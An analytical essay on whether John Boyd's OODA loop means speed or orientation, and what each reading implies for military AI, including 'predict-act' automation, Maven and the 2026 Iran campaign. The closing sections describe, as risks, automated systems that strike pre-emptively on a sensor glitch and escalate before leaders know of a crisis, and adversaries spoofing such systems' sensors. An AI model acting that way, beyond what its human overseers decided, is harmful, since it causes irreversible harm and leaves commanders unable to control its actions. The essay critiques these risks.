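# John Boyd's OODA loop and the dispute over whether it means speed

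## The case that the loop means speed, and its use for military AI

The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is the US Air Force colonel John Boyd's account of how people and organisations act against an opponent. Armed forces commonly read it as a rule that the faster side wins. Frans Osinga, who wrote the main study of Boyd's thought, and other commentators argue that Boyd cared less about raw speed than about the capacity to adapt and about orientation, which is how people interpret what they observe. Still, those who hold the speed reading can quote Boyd in support. On 4 August 1976, shortly after retiring from the Air Force, Boyd signed *New Conception for Air-to-Air Combat*, a briefing that grew out of a small contract with NASA. Its central idea was the fast transient, a quick change from one state to another. Boyd's associate Chet Richards explains this idea in *Fast transients*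 (Slightly East of New, 2010). Until about the late 1960s, fighter designers had concentrated on gaining energy, which means flying higher and faster. Boyd wanted an aircraft that could also lose energy quickly, and switch between the two while outturning its opponent. A fast transient therefore differs from high speed, because a pilot who brakes hard at the right moment can make a faster pursuer overshoot.

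On the next chart, Boyd moved beyond air combat. Fast transients suggested that, to win, "we should operate at a faster tempo than our adversaries", or inside their time scales. A side that did this would look ambiguous to its opponent, causing confusion and disorder. Boyd's closing line, "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives", was meant for war in general as well as for air combat.

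The idea recurs in "Patterns of Conflict", the long historical briefing that Boyd drafted in 1977 and revised for a decade. A slide that *Slightly East of New* (2017) reproduces repeats the advice about a faster "tempo or rhythm" and adds "or, better yet, get inside" the adversary's observation-orientation-decision-action loop. On the speed reading, the second piece of advice extends the first, because a side with a much faster tempo ends up inside its opponent's loop. A slide from "The Strategic Game of ? and ?", first drafted in 1986, supports the speed reading more clearly. As Strategic Study India's *On OODA Loops, Fast and Slow* (2015) quotes it, a faster tempo enables one to "fold adversary back inside himself", until he can neither grasp what is going on nor keep up with it.

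So the speed reading does not rest on one stray remark. Boyd tied faster tempo to victory in three briefings over about ten years.

Boyd's favourite evidence has held up less well. In the Korean War the American F-86 Sabre fought the Soviet-built MiG-15, and Boyd put the exchange rate at 11 to 1 in the Sabre's favour. He credited the Sabre's bubble canopy, which let the pilot observe more, and its hydraulic controls, which let the pilot act on a decision sooner. From Balloons to Drones' *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* counters that the ratio was inflated and that a lower one leaves little for the loop to explain. Even a ratio of 11 to 1 would prove little by itself about cycle speed, since Boyd also gave part of the credit to the Americans' better training. The correction removes the best-known illustration of the speed reading but does not refute the mechanism, which has to be judged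 on its own logic.

### How a faster cycle is supposed to win

In an invented example, two brigades, Red and Blue, contest a river line. Red needs 60 minutes to get from a report to a completed action, and Blue needs 20. At noon Red's scouts see Blue's tanks at the northern bridge, and Red's staff starts planning an attack there. By 12:20 Blue has moved the tanks south. By 12:40 Blue has blocked the road that Red's reserves need. By 13:00, when Red's attack reaches the northern bridge, Blue has crossed the river in the south. Red's plan was sensible for the situation at noon, but Blue has changed that situation three times since.

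After the missed blow, Red's staff must make sense of an empty bridge, a blocked road and a crossing, without knowing which came first or whether one of them is a feint. That takes longer than reading a single report. If Red's next cycle stretches to 80 minutes, Blue can act four times during it instead of three, even though Blue has not sped up. After a few such cycles, Red's officers begin to distrust their reports, and then perhaps their orders. This is the confusion and disorder that Boyd had in mind, and it explains why a modest advantage in time might cause a disproportionate collapse.

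Blue's advantage in the example depends on the ratio of the two cycle times, 60 divided by 20. If both brigades halve their times, to 30 and 10 minutes, Blue still acts three times per Red cycle and has gained nothing. A force that accepts the speed reading therefore has to stay faster than its opponent, however fast it already is. This helps explain why the reading so readily becomes an argument for a race.

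The example also favors Blue by assuming that Blue understands the situation correctly and that each of Blue's moves changes something Red's plan depends on. If Red had planned to stay behind fortifications for a month, Blue's three actions an hour might have mattered very little.

### From briefing slides to official language

By the mid-1990s senior officers were using the loop's four steps as common vocabulary. In a 1994 article, General Gordon Sullivan, then the US Army's chief of staff, and James Dubik expected the army of the future to observe in real time, orient continuously, decide immediately and act within "an hour or less". Osinga quotes the article in the introduction to Brown and Osinga's *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025), an edition of Boyd's recorded briefings. Sullivan and Dubik did not credit Boyd with the loop, which Osinga takes as a sign of how commonplace it had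 become.

Two years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff published *Joint Vision 2010*, which writers on Boyd often cite as the moment the speed reading became official. Osinga writes that it promised American forces "OODA-loop dominance", but he takes the phrase from a later article by Lonnie Henley. The term OODA does not appear in the document. The closest passage describes forces that can set the pace of a campaign and, where necessary, keep up "a tempo faster than the enemy's". Elsewhere the Joint Chiefs expected better awareness to let troops make "better decisions more rapidly". The document does contain the idea, but in a milder form than the slogan, because it puts control of tempo first and treats greater speed as one use of that control.

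The loop itself appears in a drawing in the follow-up volume, *Concept for Future Joint Operations*, which lists "operating well inside the enemy commander's decision cycle" among the elements of decisive operations. The volume describes orientation, the loop's second step, as using digital technology to analyse and fuse many inputs into timely, relevant information. For Boyd, orientation was the mental picture through which someone interprets what they observe, and in the full loop, which he drew in 1995, it shapes the other three elements. Once planners redefine it as data fusion, a faster processor counts as better orientation, which supplies part of the later argument for AI. The volume does state that command will still depend on the commander's judgment, experience and instincts.

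Osinga finds many of Boyd's themes in network-centric warfare, which the United States and NATO pursued from the early 2000s by linking sensors, commanders and weapons through shared networks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Colin Powell spoke of getting inside the adversary's decision cycle, and General Tommy Franks used the same idea to describe the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, the loop has become established in the military doctrine of many NATO countries. The Pentagon used related language in its 2023 AI strategy, which aimed to preserve "decision superiority on the battlefield", as Clark (2023) reported in *DOD releases AI adoption strategy*.

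### The argument for computational speed

Elise Annett, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, gives the current version of the argument in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026). She argues that events across land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum now interact faster than people can follow unaided. AI can combine incomplete data from all these domains, pick out patterns and estimate how different courses of action would turn out. Decision times then shrink, machines do more of the orienting, and advantage moves to whoever can act coherently across domains "at computational speed".

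Giordano and Annett (2026), in *The Evolution of the Loop*, make a similar case on the US Army's Mad Scientist blog and explicitly link it to Boyd. They read his loop as a lesson about operating at a tempo that disrupts an opponent's ability to perceive and respond. They argue that AI now contributes to all four steps and causes "cognitive compression", their term for a gap between sensing and action so short that a person can hardly intervene. They warn that an adversary with such systems may reach a tempo that a purely human-directed force cannot counter. Annett is an author of both pieces, so they are not independent sources.

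In the invented example, Blue's cycle falls from 20 minutes to a few seconds while Red's stays at 60 minutes, so the ratio runs into the hundreds. The argument is most convincing when a fight lasts only seconds. Against an incoming missile, a correct decision that comes a minute late is useless. The argument becomes less certain as decisions get larger, and Annett gives no measured cycle times or battle results to show how large they can get before it stops holding. Annett also recommends judging military AI by the quality of its decisions and the control of escalation, so even this version of the case does not treat speed as sufficient.

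### What "speed wins" means in the Pentagon's AI strategy

On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, issued a six-page memorandum setting out an AI strategy for the department (Department of War, 2026). One of its headings is "Speed Wins". The memorandum mentions neither Boyd nor the OODA loop, and most of what it says about speed has little to do with combat decisions, so the heading is not a clear endorsement of the view that the loop means speed.

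"Speed" refers to at least three things in this debate, each on a different timescale. In combat, a crew or a program identifies a target and chooses a response in seconds or minutes. Operational tempo is the rate at which a force acts and changes the situation compared with its opponent, and for large formations it is measured in hours and days. Updating forces and software takes weeks, months or years, as an organisation replaces its tools and learns new methods.

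Hegseth's paragraph on speed is mainly about how fast the department learns and adopts new technology. He says it must "weaponize learning speed" and treat cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables. In the orders that follow, he likewise wants the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of public release. A board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute, and any office that refuses the chief AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. Field experiments should bring feedback "within days not years". One project, Open Arsenal, is to speed up the development of new capabilities by turning intelligence into weapons in hours.

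The strategy does address combat decisions elsewhere. Its Agent Network project covers AI for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The War Department's public notice of the strategy also lists battle management agents among the projects. Hegseth asks for metrics of "operational cycle-time" for all seven lead projects but doesn't define the term, which could refer to fighting or to running the projects.

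A brigade that receives a new model every month does not necessarily shorten its 20-minute cycle, and might lengthen it for a while as staff learn how the new model errs. Hegseth's most quoted judgment, that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", appears in the paragraph about learning and adoption, so citing it in favour of letting machines choose targets faster stretches its meaning. The sentence in the memorandum closest to Boyd is about "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". It describes a contest in adaptation, which readers who put orientation first could endorse as readily as those who put speed first.

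### Objections and replies

Thomas Hughes attacked the speed reading in a 2001 article, "The Cult of the Quick". Osinga cites its complaint that speed and superior information matter relatively little at the strategic level, or in long civil wars and insurgencies. Making staff decisions in minutes does not defeat a guerrilla movement that intends to outlast its enemy by ten years. Osinga replies that Hughes concedes only in the endnotes that Boyd's ideas were more complex than this. That reply defends Boyd, but it does not answer Hughes's objection to the speed reading. Defenders of that reading would have a stronger case if they limited it to fights in which the situation changes faster than the slower side can respond.

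In a related criticism, Jim Storr, a British Army officer, called it tenuous to generalise about the command of large formations from the design of aircraft. Richards, who is far friendlier to Boyd, admits that Boyd defined the quickest rate of change precisely for air combat, but that it is unclear what the phrase means anywhere else. For a brigade one can at least count actions per hour, as in the example above, but a decisive river crossing then counts the same as a pointless change of position.

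Storr's better-known objection is to the loop itself. If a division takes 24 hours to execute an operation and at least 12 to plan one, its loop should last at least 36 hours, yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr argues that armies observe, orient and act continuously, and make decisions now and then as a result. On this view, "there is no OODA loop" and the idea of getting inside the enemy's decision cycle is deeply flawed.

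Richards accepts this as a criticism of the simple loop, the popular drawing of four steps in a circle, but not of Boyd's full loop. The full loop has feedback paths and lets orientation direct action without an explicit decision, so it already allows for the overlap that Storr describes. This defence weakens the speed reading, because "completing the loop faster" is clearest when the steps form a circle. A claim about lag still holds, since it doesn't depend on the circle. Even if Red's staff issues a fresh order every ten minutes, each order may rest on information that is an hour old, and Blue can exploit that delay.

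Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist who studied command, objected that Boyd's model leaves out delays. Orders take time to have an effect, and news of the effect takes time to come back. Suppose Red's 60 minutes consist of 10 for reports to arrive, 15 for the staff to interpret them and decide, and 35 for orders to go out and vehicles to move. An AI system that did the staff's work instantly would cut the cycle to 45 minutes, and Blue would still act twice in that time. The benefit of faster computation depends on how much of the total delay is thinking. That share may be large in cyber operations or missile defence, but it is small for a division on bad roads, which might gain more tempo from better trucks than from better AI.

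One objection remains even when all the delay is thinking. The Government of Canada's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023) compares a force with a faulty picture of the situation to a dancer who has lost balance. The force may need to stop and recover, since faster processing could just hasten a bad decision. Richards likewise notes that a force should sometimes choose a much slower tempo. Defenders of speed can accept Richards's point, since a force able to go faster can also choose to wait. They can answer the Canadian paper by arguing that a short cycle exposes mistakes sooner. Blue learns within 20 minutes that it has misjudged the bridge, while Red needs an hour. But this works only if Blue changes its mind when the evidence comes in. If its staff or software keeps fitting new reports to the same wrong assumption, Blue will repeat its error three times an hour instead of once.

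## The case that the loop means orientation and adaptability

The orientation reading starts from this danger of repeating an error quickly. On this reading, the winner is the side better able to revise its own picture of the fight and to spoil its opponent's. The main defence of this view is Osinga's *Science, Strategy and War* (2005), a Leiden doctoral thesis that became a book in 2007. Osinga, an officer in the Dutch air force, restated the argument in his 2025 introduction to the briefings. He holds that adaptability is the theme connecting all of Boyd's work, and that the speed reading covers only part of it.

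### Why every mental model needs rebuilding

Osinga begins with "Destruction and Creation", an essay that Boyd finished in September 1976. In the early 1960s, Boyd and the mathematician Thomas Christie had developed energy-maneuverability theory, which compares two fighter aircraft across their whole ranges of speed, altitude, acceleration and turn rate. According to Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean*, Boyd wondered for years why he had developed the theory when many people who knew far more aerodynamics had not, and the essay was his answer.

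Boyd argued that people want to survive on their own terms, and that to do so they must make decisions, which depend on concepts that match reality. To form a new concept, a person first pulls several old ones apart until the pieces no longer belong to any whole, a step Boyd called destructive deduction. The person then looks for a thread connecting some of the pieces, which Boyd called creative induction. *The Essence of Strategy* (Richards, 2017) reproduces a slide from "Patterns of Conflict" that gives a military example. The slide builds the German blitzkrieg from the envelopments at Leuctra and Cannae, the Mongols' flying columns, J.F.C. Fuller's tank attacks and Ludendorff's infiltration tactics.

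A new concept must be free of contradiction and match what people observe. Once it meets both requirements, people stop looking for alternatives and start refining it. Boyd thought this refining would eventually fail, and he drew on three results from mathematics and physics to explain why. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system containing whole-number arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable and cannot prove its own consistency. Werner Heisenberg showed that the uncertainties in a particle's velocity and position obey, in Boyd's version, ΔV × ΔQ > h/m, where h is Planck's constant and m is the mass. Boyd took this to mean that observers intrude on what they observe, most of all when the two are similar in scale. The second law of thermodynamics holds that entropy, or disorder, grows in a closed system. Boyd concluded that nobody can determine from within whether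 a system of ideas is sound, and that trying to do so will "expose uncertainty and generate disorder".

A headquarters staff that expects an attack in the north, for example, can read each quiet day in the south as confirmation and each report of movement there as a sign of a feint. Its picture of the situation becomes more coherent but less accurate, and only evidence that the staff does not filter through the plan can correct it. Boyd still held this idea when he drew the full loop in 1995, in which he labelled decisions as hypotheses and actions as tests. This is why the Government of Canada article recommends viewing the loop through the scientific method.

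### Armies as systems that adapt

Osinga then extends the argument from one mind to a whole force by describing armies as complex adaptive systems. Such a system consists of many agents (nerve cells, species, firms, soldiers) that act at the same time and respond to one another, so each keeps changing the conditions the others face. The system also has internal models of its surroundings and can revise them. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann distinguished three levels of adaptation. A system can respond within its current model, as a thermostat does, it can replace the model, or it can fail to cope and disappear while systems with better models survive. For example, a brigade that expects an attack on a bridge might move its reserve there as planned, or it might stop believing that the enemy wants the bridge. If it does neither in time, it may be destroyed.

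Some of this vocabulary is Osinga's more than Boyd's. Gell-Mann's book appeared in 1994, after Boyd's final version of "Patterns of Conflict" in December 1986. Boyd wrote of organisms, open systems and an "organic whole" in his earlier briefings, and of self-organisation and emergence in his last one. But the aim Osinga attributes to him appears on the slides of "Patterns", where Boyd wrote that the strategic aim is to "diminish adversary's capacity to adapt while improving our capacity to ...".

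Boyd's method was to isolate the opponent. In "The Strategic Game of ? and ?", he wrote that living systems are open systems and die out if they stop communicating with the outside world. A force should therefore attack whatever holds the enemy together. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* (Price, 2023) quotes his 1989 lectures at Quantico, in which he said to find "those bonds, those connections that permit that organic whole to exist". A headquarters and its artillery may both survive a battle untouched, but if neither believes the other's messages, they no longer fight as one force.

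### What Boyd wrote about orientation and pace

"Orientation is the Schwerpunkt," Boyd wrote in "Organic Design for Command and Control", using the German military term for the focus of the main effort, which every other effort should serve. He gave it this importance because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. In his account, orientation includes genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experience and unfolding circumstances, so it covers far more than the latest data.

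In "Patterns," Boyd named four qualities that let a force shape and adapt to its surroundings: variety, rapidity, harmony and initiative. Only rapidity is about speed. Boyd warned that a force without a variety of possible moves gives its adversary the chance to read events and adapt to them. A brigade that made the same move every 20 minutes would soon be easy to ambush. Osinga adds that a constant fast pace is itself a pattern that an opponent can learn, so a force should vary its speed.

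Other passages fit badly with a simple rule to act faster. Near the end of "Patterns", Boyd praised "quicker changes of rhythm and pattern", which can include changes to a slower rhythm. He also wanted the fast tempo of small units to work within "the slower rhythm but larger pattern at higher levels", so that the whole force would stay coherent. If a corps changed its plan as often as a platoon changes direction, its platoons would have no stable plan to work from. Osinga concludes that the speed reading is valid only for tactics, where a force can win by turning information into action sooner. For strategy, Boyd wrote more about breaking an opponent's cohesion, and for grand strategy, about drawing uncommitted states to one's own side.

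In "Patterns" Boyd wrote that blitzkrieg and guerrilla forces act in a "more indistinct, more irregular, and quicker manner" than their adversaries. Osinga includes the words "and thus not just fast" in his quotation of this sentence, but they are not on the slide that Richards reproduces. They are still a fair gloss, and Boyd's own examples support it. He lists China from 1927 to 1949 and South Vietnam from 1958 to 1975 among the successful guerrilla wars. A movement that needs 22 years to win is not "quicker" in the sense of finishing sooner, though its individual raids may be quick.

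### From uncertainty to chaos

Boyd wanted to enmesh the adversary in "uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear, panic, chaos". Price argues that Boyd chose the order deliberately and that the words describe a spiral, in which each stage leads to the next unless somebody stops it, and is harder to recover from than the one before. For example, a headquarters might receive two contradictory reports and wait for a third, so its next order goes out late. If this keeps happening, units begin to distrust the headquarters, and some act on their own while others do nothing. An attack at that point would hit people who no longer expect help. On this account, an attacker can start with a small action. Price's example is the Doolittle Raid on Tokyo, which did relatively light damage but was meant to shake Japanese confidence.

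Price acknowledges that Boyd does not call this a spiral in his slides. The words appear in the same order again in "Patterns", which supports Price's view that Boyd intended the sequence. In "The Strategic Game", however, Boyd expected "various combinations" of uncertainty, doubt, self-deception, indecision, fear and other states, which sounds less like a fixed sequence. It seems safer to read the list as describing how small delays and doubts compound than as a sequence of stages in which planners could place an enemy.

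The spiral does not require the attacker to be fast. Price points out that an insurgent can hold the initiative at a slower tempo by outlasting the opponent, and that the American manual on joint planning also allows for slower operations.

### Speed and quickness

Chuck Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, held that Boyd came to care about quickness, which many people confuse with raw speed. In *Speed versus Quickness*, a note he wrote in 2015, Spinney (2025) explains the difference with two adversaries, A and B, of which B has the faster loop. A plans to strike at one point and spends months persuading B that it will strike at another. Without B knowing, A can also monitor what B believes and feed it more of whatever works. When A strikes, B rushes to the wrong place, and its speed only gets it there sooner. Once B realizes its mistake, the shock and the danger can turn confusion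 into panic.

Spinney says that Boyd would have called A the quicker side because A controlled the pace and shape of events. Used loosely, this definition makes quickness mean the same thing as winning, since any victor can be called quicker after the fact. Spinney partly avoids this problem by tying A's advantage to its ability to monitor B's beliefs, which an outsider could check before the battle. He also grants that B's speed could still save B if A failed to press its advantage.

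The example loosely follows the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies invented an army under George Patton to suggest a landing at the Pas-de-Calais, and by reading German codes they could tell that the deception was working. German units had faster loops at the tactical level, Spinney writes, but Hitler and the high command held back tanks long enough for the Allies to secure a beachhead. Six months later the Germans organised their Ardennes offensive over secure land lines, and it took the Allies completely by surprise. The two episodes allow only a rough comparison of the Allies with and without a view into German thinking, because much else had changed in between.

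Kummer (2025), in *A few thoughts on "Speed versus Quickness"*, doubts the Normandy example. He finds little evidence that the deception meaningfully affected German deployments, and blames Hitler's command structure instead. Hitler heard of the landings only around noon, together with his generals' request to move the tanks, and released them that afternoon. Nobody can say what releasing them a few hours earlier would have changed. Kummer's account weakens D-Day as evidence for orientation but gives little support to the speed reading, because fast German units still had to wait for Hitler's permission.

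In a reply posted under Kummer's piece, William Lind, another writer on Boyd's ideas, cites Afghanistan as a case where the slower side won. He describes the American loops as slow, but the Taliban's as "almost geologic". The Taliban needed only for each generation to go on fighting, whereas the Americans needed the war to end. This is a counterexample to the rule that the faster side wins, but it is weaker evidence for the importance of orientation, since the Taliban may have won because they lived there and could wait.

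Richards's advice that a force may sometimes choose a much slower tempo introduces *The Long Slow OODA Loop* (2015), an essay by Dean Lenane, a car-parts executive. The essay describes how the Mongol general Subutai placed agents in cities up to ten years before attacking them. Its other main case, the 1972 world chess championship, better separates orientation from speed, because chess players alternate moves and neither can act more often. Bobby Fischer lost the first game, forfeited the second in a dispute over cameras, and had the third moved to a smaller room without an audience. He won it, and later surprised Boris Spassky by playing an opening he had never used before. Spassky recovered his composure only around game 11, when he was too far behind. Lenane notes that people still debate whether Fischer's behaviour was calculated. Fischer may simply have played better, but if he did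 disorient Spassky, he did so without a faster cycle.

### Does orientation matter because it saves time?

Osinga writes that the idea of outpacing an opponent through faster cycles is "not incorrect" and that Boyd frequently suggested as much, but objects that this interpretation leaves out most of what Boyd wrote.

Boyd wrote about speed and orientation in the same periods, so the two readings can't be reconciled by assigning speed to his early work and orientation to his later work. He finished "Destruction and Creation" a month after the air-combat briefing in which he recommended a faster tempo and also cited Gödel, Heisenberg and the second law of thermodynamics. Richards dates "Organic Design", in which orientation is the Schwerpunkt, to May 1987, and "The Strategic Game", in which Boyd again praises a faster tempo, to June 1987.

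In "The Strategic Game" Boyd joined the two ideas. He asked what followed from Gödel, Heisenberg, the second law and the tests of two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and YF-17, taken together. Energy calculations had predicted a close contest between the fighters, but the YF-16 won easily, which Boyd attributed to its fast transients. He concluded that a faster tempo folds the adversary back inside himself. In a passage that Richards (2017) quotes in *Far from Analogies*, Boyd continued that this pressure twists the adversary's mental images, overloads his capacity to adapt and finally collapses his ability to carry on. Speed comes first in this chain, but it wins by disrupting the opponent's orientation.

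Boyd also valued good orientation for the time it saves. In "Organic Design" he wanted leaders and subordinates to share experience so that they could "more quickly" form similar impressions. He preferred implicit understanding to explicit instructions because it gave "a favorable mismatch in friction and time". In "Patterns", even harmony and initiative serve to compress one's own time, and the briefing's closing list of fundamental concepts begins with "Compress own time and stretch-out adversary time".

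Orientation saves time, but it also determines whether an action affects anything the opponent depends on, and extra speed cannot make up for an action that doesn't. In Spinney's example, B would have done better with a slower loop and an accurate picture. If two forces understand the situation equally well, nothing in Boyd's texts suggests that the slower one should be favoured. The readings differ when a force has to pause to improve its picture. On the speed reading the pause is a loss, but on the orientation reading it may be the best use of the time.

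### Borrowed science and selective history

James Hasik criticized the foundations of Boyd's work in a 2013 article, "Beyond the Briefing". According to Osinga, Hasik argues that Boyd's method is argument by analogy and pseudoscience, because it applies theorems from mathematics, thermodynamics and quantum mechanics to social life without justification.

Richards answers that Boyd applied the principles directly, rather than by analogy, to people's concepts and to how well those concepts match reality. This works better for some principles than for others. Richards accepts that Heisenberg's equation does not pertain to social systems, and keeps only the idea that an observer influences what he observes. The equation's limit on knowing both position and velocity scales with Planck's constant divided by mass, which for a 50-tonne tank is about 10⁻³⁸ square metres per second, far too small for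 a scout to notice. Richards thinks Gödel's theorems could reasonably cover a person's system of concepts. That is doubtful, since they concern formal systems with axioms and rules of proof, and a commander's picture of a battle has neither.

Boyd's conclusion does not depend on the theorems. A set of beliefs can be consistent and still false, and people can discover the error only by checking the beliefs against something outside them. Hasik's objection therefore weakens Boyd's proof more than his advice. Osinga replies that Heisenberg, Gell-Mann and other eminent scientists also carried ideas across disciplines. That precedent does not justify any particular step in Boyd's argument, and Osinga concedes that some of the borrowing may seem improper.

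Critics also accuse Boyd of choosing his history to suit his theory. Osinga largely agrees, writing that Boyd "cherry-picked" cases to support patterns he had already seen in air combat and relied on secondary sources. In an article for the Marine Corps Association, Thomas Greenwood and Frank Hoffman, who admire Boyd, object to his contempt for battles of attrition, which are sometimes unavoidable. Osinga answers that Boyd accepted the merits of attrition in principle and examined failures and countermeasures as well as successes.

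Boyd's slides list twelve successful and five unsuccessful blitzkrieg campaigns, and the same numbers for guerrilla wars. But he counted the 1941 campaign in Russia as a success and the following winter there as a separate failure, so the totals depend on where he divided a campaign. The lists also do not record which side went through the loop faster or understood the situation better, so they cannot show whether speed or orientation decided the outcome.

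## What the two readings imply for AI in war

What Boyd meant is a separate question from whether faster decisions win. Boyd could have taught that speed wins and been wrong, or he could have put orientation first and still welcomed machines that orient well. In *Untying the OODA Loop* (2026), Sam White, deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the US Army War College, takes Boyd to mean that a side wins by running its loop faster than its opponent. Yet White warns that automating the loop for speed sacrifices its ability to correct itself.

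### From the loop to "predict-act"

White thinks military technology is changing the loop in three stages. In the first, software merges observation and orientation into what White calls recognition. The F-35 fighter, for example, combines its radar, cameras and data links into one picture on the pilot's visor. In the second, anticipation, programs use an enemy's past movements, supply routes and terrain to forecast where it will set up defences days later. In the third, "predict-act", the system acts on a forecast without a human decision once its confidence passes a preset threshold. The commander's role is to set that threshold beforehand. White says the Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome air defences already work this way, as do Ukrainian attack drones that finish their approach on their own under heavy jamming.

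White advises commanders to demand near-certainty in an unclear crisis and to accept less in fast defensive fights. Arithmetic supports this advice. If a needless action does harm F and a failure to act when needed does harm M, acting is better when confidence that action is needed exceeds F / (F + M). If losing a ship is 999 times as bad as wasting an interceptor, the crew should want the system to fire whenever confidence that a threat is real exceeds 0.1 percent. If a mistaken pre-emptive strike is 99 times as bad as failing to pre-empt a real attack, the threshold is 99 percent.

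This only works if forecasts made with 99 percent confidence come true 99 times in 100, and an enemy who controls what the sensors pick up can prevent that. White expects adversaries to feed false signals into such systems to provoke a predictable move. A higher threshold gives little protection, because a convincing fake also raises the system's confidence. The faster side then rushes to the wrong place, like Spinney's deceived adversary, but with even less time to notice the error.

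White also worries about what happens when both sides automate. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, competing trading algorithms drove the stock market down and, by White's account, erased roughly a trillion dollars in minutes. White imagines a similar event between nuclear powers, in which a sensor glitch causes one side's AI to act pre-emptively and this triggers the other side's AI before any leader knows a crisis has begun.

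The analogy understates the danger because the damage in war is harder to reverse. Share prices recovered most of their losses that afternoon, and an exchange can suspend trading for everyone, but a missile strike cannot be undone. The analogy also overstates the risk of escalation, at least for now, because the air defences on White's list shoot down incoming weapons, which gives an opponent's systems little to retaliate against. White's "flash war" requires states to give the same freedom to systems that strike first.

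### Can a machine orient?

Annett expects machines to do more of the orienting, and if they can do it well, the orientation reading gives no reason to keep them from doing it. But combining many reports into a single picture is a different task from noticing that the picture is wrong and replacing it, and orienting involves both.

Suppose a program puts the chance of an enemy attack in the north at 95 percent and in the south at 5 percent. It then detects a tank column in the south. Its model gives such a column a 2 percent chance of appearing before a northern attack and a 60 percent chance before a southern one. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the north fall from 19 to 1 to 19 × 0.02 / 0.60, or about 0.6 to 1, which is a probability of 39 percent. That calculation is correct given the model, but if this enemy sends a column south as a feint before half of its northern attacks, the sighting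 should lower the probability only to 94 percent. And if the enemy is really planning a landing from the sea, which is not on the program's list, no amount of data will raise that possibility above zero until a person or the software adds it.

James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that this needs people. Machine learning finds patterns in past data, so its predictions get worse where data are scarce, as with nuclear war, or where an enemy has tampered with them. People can reason from a puzzling fact to its best explanation and question their own thinking. Johnson thinks AI's weaknesses are structural and doubts that engineers can patch them.

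Michael Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, is more hopeful about the first task. He thinks AI's most transformative effect may be on orientation, because it can combine more data than any staff could read, and he expects later systems to keep updating their models of the adversary. But he fears that a force that hands orientation to opaque algorithms will become brittle when faced with surprise or deception. An unnamed expert told him that armed forces aim their sensors based on what they have already analysed, and analyse what they believe they need to know. Raska also warns of a "digital fog of war", in which staff can no longer check where a machine's conclusions came from. Headquarters staff would then suffer the confusion that Boyd wanted to inflict on the enemy.

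White compares the stage called recognition to psychologist Gary Klein's finding that experienced leaders match a situation to a familiar pattern instead of comparing options. A reader who replied to White objects that Klein's leaders also notice when something expected is missing and imagine how a plan might fail. On this view, a fused picture is mostly better observation, and a force that mistakes it for orientation may skip orientation.

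Part of Johnson's argument, which concerns the machine learning of 2022, is out of date. In September 2025 the US Air Force gave military staff and AI tools a set of planning problems that included protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) explains that the scenario was unfamiliar to both the people and the software, yet the best tool produced a far higher share of usable plans. An unfamiliar problem alone is no longer enough to make such software fail. However, the tool's developers had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form it could use, so people had done some of the orienting for it. The organisers also gave everyone about 20 pages of briefing, with figures on how likely each weapon was to defeat a given target, and the experiment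 did not require anyone to work out that a briefing was false.

This favours the view that AI will speed up data fusion and the planning that follows from it. It doesn't show whether a machine can replace a false picture of the situation while an enemy works to maintain it, which is the most important question under the orientation reading. It also doesn't show that people would do better.

### Where does speed pay?

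A missile that comes over the horizon 30 kilometres from a ship at 900 metres per second arrives in about 33 seconds. An officer who takes 20 seconds to confirm the threat leaves 13 seconds for the interceptor. The speed reading is right here in its simplest form, partly because the question is narrow. Engineers and commanders also did most of the orienting years earlier, when they settled what a hostile missile looks like and what to do about it.

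Owen Daniels (2021) doubts that this logic scales up in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, a paper for the NATO-accredited Joint Air Power Competence Centre. A fighter pilot faces one opponent with limited information, but a campaign involves many people whose loops run at different speeds and depend on one another. Bad information can enter at any of these connections, and rapid action can carry the mistake further. Daniels also warns that a side might go through its own loop so quickly that it loses touch with what its adversary is doing and misses the best moment to act. Storr had similar doubts about applying lessons from aircraft to divisions.

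In a crisis, delay can be useful because it gives the other side time to signal or back down. Daniels cites a 2020 wargame by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, in which decisions at machine speed led to quicker escalation. The machines also struggled to respond to signals of de-escalation as people might. A wargame can show that this escalation is possible but not how likely it is, and machines may have become better at reading signals since 2020. The pressure to automate is mutual, though. Johnson notes that researchers writing in the Chinese military's newspaper also expect AI to automate the loop.

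The largest recent case of AI-aided speed in a campaign is Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven is a program from the company Palantir that combines intelligence data and supports decisions. It lets staff plan a strike in minutes rather than the hours or days it used to take, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

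O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By the end of the first month they had struck 13,000, or more than 400 a day. Almost nine months into the war, Khamenei's son led Iran, which was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

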